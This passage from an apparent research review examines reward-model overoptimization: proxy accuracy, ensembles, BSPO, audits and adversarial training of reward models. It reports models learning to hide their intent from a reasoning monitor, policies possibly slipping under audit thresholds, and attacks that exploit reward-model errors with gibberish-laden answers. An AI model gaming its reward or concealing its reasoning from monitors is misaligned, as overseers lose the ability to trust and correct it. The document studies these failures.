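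### Does accuracy predict the outcome?

If the position of the peak depends on the proxy's quality, developers would like to measure that quality on a test set before optimizing. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. The ten models gave 90 gold-proxy pairs. For each pair, the researchers divided the gold-score gain from optimizing against the proxy by the gain from optimizing against the gold model with the same settings.

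Accuracy and this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The paper calls the relationship weak, which seems to understate it, though the 90 pairs were built from only ten models and are far from independent. In practice, proxies of similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. But when researchers picked the most accurate proxy, its policy typically ranked first or second among the candidates.

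Theory gives a reason to expect some link. In the earlier model of independent, normally distributed noise, let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and gold scores. The paper computes the accuracy numerically, but it has a closed form. With the arcsine in degrees,

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/180

An accuracy of 75 percent corresponds to ρ = 0.71. The real share of any gain in proxy score is ρ², so half the gain is false. Wang, Du and colleagues divide each score by its own standard deviation, which makes the real share ρ and the capture index 1 − ρ, or 0.29.

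Their data allow a rough check. The proxies in their reinforcement learning runs had a correlation of 0.71 with the gold score, and the four best-of-n values in the table above average 0.31, so independent noise could account for most of the false gain under best-of-n. It can't account for the results under reinforcement learning, where the index at 4 nats was well below 0.29 in three of the four combinations and 0.45 in the other, and by step 600 was between 0.41 and 0.66 in all four. By then the policies had found errors that seldom show up in random pairs of answers from the starting policies, which are the pairs a single accuracy figure averages over.

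*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found something similar when it varied the test set. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the preferred answer in each test pair came from near the top of the gold ranking and the rejected one from the middle. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better. Test answers should apparently resemble those that optimization will produce. Even then, prediction can fail in particular areas. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with mathematics results under best-of-n, but 0.15 under PPO.

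The study of direct training methods was more discouraging, finding little or no relation between the accuracy of the implied reward and win rates under DPO or SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Gao and colleagues had suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization. Later evidence mostly contradicts this as a general rule, although accuracy still helps distinguish bad proxies from good ones.

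### Policies that aim at the scorer

The results so far concern policies that find a proxy's errors by accident. Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might break down once a policy manipulates the proxy on purpose, because the change could be abrupt and a smooth curve fitted to weaker policies would not predict it.

Some evidence from 2025 concerns reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Wang, Du and colleagues cite a study in which Baker and colleagues optimized models against a monitor that read those steps, and the models learned to hide their intent. After such training, a developer can learn little from clean reasoning about what the policy is doing.

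Wang, Du and colleagues looked for a cruder sign in their own small policies, text addressed to the grader, and found no true instance in 46,500 outputs. A subtler test was ambiguous. In some runs they checked an answer against the gold score whenever the main proxy rated it above a second proxy by more than a set threshold, and penalised it if the main proxy had overrated it. The number of answers just below the threshold was then 3.7 percent higher than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1 percent when the checks were random. The 95 percent interval for the difference, −0.2 to 7.6 points, includes zero. Even a firm result would not establish deliberate evasion, since reinforcement learning can favour answers that escape a penalty without the policy representing the rule.

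These policies have 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the fact that they did not address the grader is weak evidence about much more capable models. A gold-model experiment would find it harder to detect a trick that works on reward models in general, such as a confident false claim that the answer has already passed a check. A gold model of the same kind as the proxy might also reward that claim, and the gold curve would keep rising.

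## Comparing remedies by gold score

Many papers use a gold model to rank remedies for overoptimization. Researchers train a policy with each remedy, score all the policies with the same gold model, and recommend the remedy with the highest score. The gold model can be less accurate for this purpose than for locating a peak, because the order can be right even if every score is wrong.

Let H₁ and H₂ be the average human value of the answers that two remedies produce, and let B₁ and B₂ be the amounts by which the gold model overrates them. The difference in gold score is

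G₁ − G₂ = (H₁ − H₂) + (B₁ − B₂)

If the gold model overrates two remedies' answers equally, the biases cancel and it ranks the remedies as people would. If the biases differ, the order is still right as long as the difference between them is smaller than the difference between the true values. In the AlpacaFarm study, the simulated and human rankings of six systems had a correlation of 0.94, although their win rates differed by up to 8 points.

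It is hard to guarantee that a gold model is equally biased across remedies, because remedies change the answers in ways that the gold model may score wrongly. One remedy shortens the answers, another lengthens them, and a third keeps them close to the proxy's training text.

### Ensembles of proxies

The best-known remedy scores each answer with several proxies, in the hope that they won't all overrate it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways to combine their scores:

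mean = the average score

worst case = the lowest score

variance penalty = the average score − λ · (the variance of the scores)

Suppose four proxies give an answer 0 and the fifth gives it 10. The mean is 2, so the policy still gains by exploiting the faulty proxy. The worst-case score is 0. The variance is 16, so with λ = 0.5 the penalized score is 2 − 0.5 × 16 = −6.

The gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters and came from another model family, Pythia, so shared pretraining could not give them the same errors as the gold model. However, the gold model labeled all their preference training data. The five members of each ensemble had the same pretrained model and training data and differed only in their random seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that members of such ensembles tend to make the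 same errors.

With the 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n up to n = 12,500, ensembles using the mean, the worst case or a variance penalty all improved the final gold score by about 30 percent over a single proxy. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, the improvement was about 75 percent (up to 70 percent in the abstract). With these noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, but the worst case and the variance penalty did not.

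Those percentages depend on where the gold score's zero is set. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a gain of 75 percent, but adding one point to both scores makes it 21 percent. The paper's appendix also reports win rates, which avoid this problem but still depend on the same gold model. With noisy labels, the three ensembles beat a single proxy on 57.8 to 58.3 percent of prompts. The mean ensemble did about as well as the other two, even though it was the only one that overoptimized.

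Under PPO without a KL penalty, worst-case optimization and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single proxy needed a KL penalty of 0.2 and lost much of its gold score. This loss is unsurprising if a KL penalty works like early stopping, as results from 2022 suggested.

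Some evidence for the mechanism does not depend on the gold model. With noisy labels, the variance among the five proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximized their mean, but only by about 20 percent when it maximized the variance-penalized score. Maximizing the mean therefore let the policy move towards answers on which the proxies disagreed, and the penalty mostly prevented this.

The sample answers in the appendix show what a ranking by gold score can miss. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single proxy named the right one, then repeatedly said that it is a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty wrote a tidy paragraph but placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of downtown. The researchers call the ensembles' answers strong, and they are more readable. The paper does not give gold scores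 for individual answers, so it is unclear whether the gold model penalized the false distance.

### Tuning on the gold score

In the main PPO comparison, the researchers chose the KL penalty that gave each method its best final gold score. With noisy labels, this was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for the other methods. They also reported best-of-n results for the variance penalty at λ = 0.5 because that value performed best.

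A developer training a real assistant cannot compare remedies by gold score because there isn't one. The proxy's score usually keeps rising whether or not quality does. The developer can pay people to compare a few policies, but usually not a policy for every combination of settings.

Tuning the KL penalty on gold scores can also favour the wrong remedy. Suppose remedy A has a gold score of 1.0 at one KL penalty and 0.2 at three others, while remedy B scores 0.8 at all four. After tuning, A looks better. But a developer without gold scores who picked one of the four penalties at random would average 0.4 with A and 0.8 with B.

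The ensemble results hold up fairly well against this objection. Worst-case optimization and the variance penalty matched or beat the average single proxy at every KL penalty tested, and most values of λ worked, so their advantage over a single proxy does not depend on the tuning. The claim that a KL penalty of 0.01 is enough is more vulnerable, because the researchers needed the gold curve to see that overoptimization had stopped.

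A second example is constrained PPO, a baseline in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that raises the proxy score only up to a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers trained several policies without a constraint, found the proxy score at which each one's gold score began to fall, and took the most conservative value. Even with gold scores used to set the threshold, the baseline did not work well. The proxy score stayed near the threshold while the gold score kept changing, so the proxy score at which overoptimization began in one run was not a reliable guide to where it would begin in another.

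### Keeping the policy to familiar text

That paper is mainly about behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), a remedy that tries to stop the policy from writing text unlike the proxy's training data. The proxy keeps its original language-model output next to the new scoring layer, and the researchers train that output on the answers in the preference data so that it estimates how likely each next token would be in such data. When the policy produces a token with an estimated probability below one in ten thousand, BSPO assigns the lowest possible value to the continuation, and the policy learns to avoid such tokens.

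The researchers first checked whether the proxy is less reliable when answers contain unlikely tokens. In three runs, it agreed with the gold model on 72 to 76 percent of pairs when the policy's answers contained only likely tokens, and on 58 to 62 percent when they contained unlikely ones.

They then compared BSPO with plain PPO, a KL penalty, constrained PPO and two kinds of ensemble, one using the worst-case score and the other a variance penalty. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the proxies had 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. BSPO's gold score rose throughout training with every proxy and ended highest. Most of the alternatives overoptimized, and the researchers argue that ensembles fail because all their members can overrate the same unfamiliar answer. Two gold-scored studies therefore give different impressions of ensembles.

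The researchers also ran a test they call non-synthetic, with GPT-4o as the judge instead of people. They trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, optimized policies against it, and had GPT-4o compare the policies' answers after 79 and 158 training steps.

| Policy | Win rate against the starting policy, step 79 | Step 158 | Elo rating, step 79 | Step 158 |
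|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% | 1182 | 1164 |
| Worst-case ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% | 1202 | 1195 |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% | 1225 | 1254 |

BSPO came first under both scorers, but the rest of the ranking is much less certain. Most of the reported win rates are exact fractions of 252, so the test probably used about 250 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 3 points. At step 158, BSPO beat the worst-case ensemble in 56.7 percent of direct comparisons, about two standard errors above an even split. The ensemble beat plain PPO in 54.0 percent, which could easily be chance. The paper describes a severe decline in plain PPO between the two checkpoints, but the earlier checkpoint beat the later one in only 52.6 percent of comparisons. GPT-4o did not judge the KL penalty, constrained PPO or the variance-penalized ensemble.

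The paper discusses these results as human evaluation, but GPT-4o judged the policies and no person took part. The gold model in the main experiment was trained on UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4, an earlier model from the same developer. Agreement between the gold ranking and GPT-4o's therefore partly reflects this shared origin, although GPT-4o did judge policies that the gold model had no part in training.

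### Attacks that the gold model has to recognize

Some studies also use the gold score to define the problem that the remedy is meant to fix. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for bad answers that a reward model scores highly, then trained the reward model to reject them. They found these answers by training an attacking policy with reinforcement learning. The policy's reward was the target reward model's score minus a multiple of a second reward model's score, as long as the target rated the answer above the starting policy's average for that prompt.

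In the synthetic setting, the targets were 8-billion-parameter proxies, and the gold model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, labelled their data. Under the looser of two criteria, an attack succeeds if it produces a pair of answers that the target and the gold model rank in opposite orders. The stricter criterion requires the target's score to be above the starting policy's average and the gold score more than 1.96 standard deviations below it. The paper calls this the bottom 5 percent, but for normally distributed scores it is the bottom 2.5 percent. On test prompts, the attacks always met both criteria. Answers from an ordinary overoptimized policy met the looser criterion 7.6 percent of the time and the stricter one 1.3 percent of the time.

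Under this definition, an attack fails if both models overrate the answer and succeeds if the gold model wrongly gives it a low score. The target, the gold model and the attacking policy were all built on Llama 3.1 models, so they could plausibly share errors. Training on these attacks would teach the proxy to avoid only the errors that the gold model does not make.

Outside the synthetic setting, Bukharin and colleagues attacked three public reward models and used three judges in place of the gold score. One judge was a group of four human annotators, who labelled about 50 pairs per method, and the other two were the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B. The table gives the share of attacks that each judge rated successful.

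| Reward model under attack | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The second row is the gold model, whose scores served as the truth for the synthetic experiments in one half of the paper. In the other half, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained to look for the model's errors found them on most prompts. The model gave high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle. The synthetic experiments never optimized a policy directly against it, so this weakness may not have affected them.

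The judges also disagreed most about that model. Llama 405B, which belongs to the same model family, accepted 24 percent of the attacks, while people accepted 83 percent. A shared error would produce this pattern, but this is a single case.

The new attack ranked first for every combination of reward model and judge, but second place depended on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as judge, an older method that swaps words for synonyms was more successful than ordinary overoptimization against all three reward models. With Llama 405B as judge, the order reversed each time. Switching judges changed the order only of methods whose results were close.

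The remedy adds about 1,000 successful attacks to the proxy's training data as rejected answers and repeats the process once. By gold score, it raised the best policy's quality only slightly and mainly delayed the decline. In the setting without a gold model, policies trained against the retrained proxy stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as ordinarily trained policies. Those runs were scored by Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the Nemotron 70B reward model, which the attacks had fooled. The remedy took about three times the computation of ordinary training.

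### When the gold score enters training

Wang, Du and colleagues tested remedies that use the gold model during training. Their random audits, described earlier, replace the proxy score with the gold score, minus any fine, for a share of the answers. They kept the product of the audit rate and the fine size constant, so rarer audits carried heavier fines. Targeted audits check an answer only if the main proxy scores it much higher than a second proxy does.

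A policy trained partly on gold scores could learn to exploit the gold model's errors too, so the researchers used the win rate from two Gemma 4 judges as their main outcome. The judges compared each final policy with its starting point on 300 prompts. All runs used a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy. The cross-family ensemble added a Llama proxy and took the lower of the two proxies' scores.

| Remedy | Gold score | Judge win rate | Average length in tokens |
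|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score as the full reward | 2.24 | 75.7% | 525 |
| Targeted audits (about 8% of answers) | 1.67 | 73.1% | 470 |
| Random audits of 20%, light fines | 1.90 | 71.4% | 504 |
| Random audits of 5%, medium fines | 1.71 | 70.9% | 416 |
| Random audits of 5%, no fines | 1.73 | 68.0% | 423 |
| Random audits of 2%, heavy fines | 1.72 | 67.2% | 479 |
| No remedy | 1.67 | 66.6% | 424 |
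| Cross-family ensemble | 1.78 | 61.4% | 728 |
| Length penalty | 1.27 | 60.4% | 152 |

The gold-score and judge rankings agree on the best and the worst, but their rank correlation across all nine rows is only 0.48. The cross-family ensemble is third by gold score, but the judges ranked it below no remedy. They ranked targeted audits second, though these tie with no remedy by gold score.

The table allows a rough check of the equal-bias condition. From the length penalty to no remedy, and from no remedy to the full gold reward, each standard deviation of gold score added about 16 points to the win rate. At that rate, the ensemble's gold score predicts a win rate of about 68 percent, 7 points more than it achieved. Targeted audits did 6 or 7 points better than predicted. These errors are larger than most of the gaps between remedies, so the gold score cannot rank these remedies as the judges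 do.

The audits led the researchers to distrust the gold score, but the ensemble had the largest shortfall even though its training reward did not include that score. If they had kept the gold model as the only scorer for the remedies that didn't use it, they would have reported that the ensemble helped.

The judges may be wrong instead. No person compared these answers, and both judges come from one model family. The ensemble's answers averaged 728 tokens with a limit of 1,024, so the limit may have cut many of them off, and a judge could reasonably prefer a shorter, finished answer. The ensemble's results also come from only two random seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

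The length penalty may have done badly because of how the researchers tuned it. They chose its strength in 150-step pilot runs, where it kept answers within 4 percent of their original length (about 230 tokens, down from 240). By step 600, the answers had shrunk to 152 tokens. A weaker penalty might have done better, so the result is poor evidence against length penalties in general.

Among the audits, the judges preferred frequent light fines to rare heavy ones. Each tenfold increase in the audit rate added 3.9 points to the win rate (95 percent interval, 1.6 to 6.5). The capture index was nearly the same at the two lower audit rates, 0.20 at 2 percent and 0.21 at 5 percent. The researchers attribute part of the difference between frequent and rare fines to instability, because a rare, very large fine dominates the training update in which it falls.

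The researchers also used gold scores to tune these audits. In pilot runs, they chose the overall size of the fines from three values by how much of the gap between ordinary training and full gold reward each one closed. Outside the laboratory, people would have to do the gold model's scoring. Each run generated about 307,000 answers, so auditing 5 percent would take more than 15,000 human judgments. People would have to give each judgment as a score on the proxy's scale, which they do not naturally do.

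### Two ensembles, two verdicts

The 2023 ensembles clearly beat a single proxy, but the 2026 ensemble lost to one, according to the judges. The experiments differ in almost every part of their design.

| | *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* | Wang, Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five copies of one Pythia model with different seeds | One Qwen proxy and one Llama proxy |
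| Combination | Mean, worst case or variance penalty | Worst case |
| Proxy's training comparisons | 46,000, with or without 25% flipped | 3,000 (Qwen) or 20,000 (Llama), none flipped |
| Proxy's held-out accuracy | 60 to 75% | About 80% |
| KL penalty | Chosen for each method by gold score | 0.005 |
| Longest answer allowed | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Single proxy without a remedy | Overoptimizes | Gold score levels off |
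| Ensemble against single proxy, by gold score | Better | Slightly better |
| Ensemble against single proxy, by judges | Not tested | Worse |

Both ensembles beat a single proxy by gold score, so the change of sign comes from the choice of scorer. The gain was much smaller in 2026, when the policy's gold score rose only about a tenth more from its starting point with the ensemble than without it. The 2023 proxies were weaker and noisier, which left more overoptimization for an ensemble to correct. In 2026, a moderate KL penalty had already prevented most of the decline.

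The limit on length may matter as much. The 2023 policies could write at most 256 tokens, while the 2026 ensemble's answers averaged 728. The worst-case rule may have encouraged longer answers, because a policy gains under it only by raising whichever score is lower, and so has to score well on both proxies. Answers from Qwen policies grew to 847 tokens when trained against the Llama proxy alone and 420 with the Qwen proxy alone, and the ensemble's average lies between the two. This suggests that what the Llama proxy rewarded drove the lengthening, although the researchers did not test this.

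The gold model's bias towards length probably explains only part of the ensemble's lead in gold score. Wang, Du and colleagues estimated how the gold score changes with length among answers to the same prompt. At their rate for a Qwen policy trained on a Qwen proxy, going from 424 to 728 tokens adds about 0.03 standard deviations, while the ensemble's lead was 0.11.

Separating the causes would take one experiment that tests both kinds of ensemble with the same proxies, the same KL penalty, and a generous length limit. Human raters would need to compare only the final policies. Distinguishing win rates of 61 and 67 percent against a common starting point takes about 1,000 comparisons per policy, and comparing the two policies directly would take fewer.
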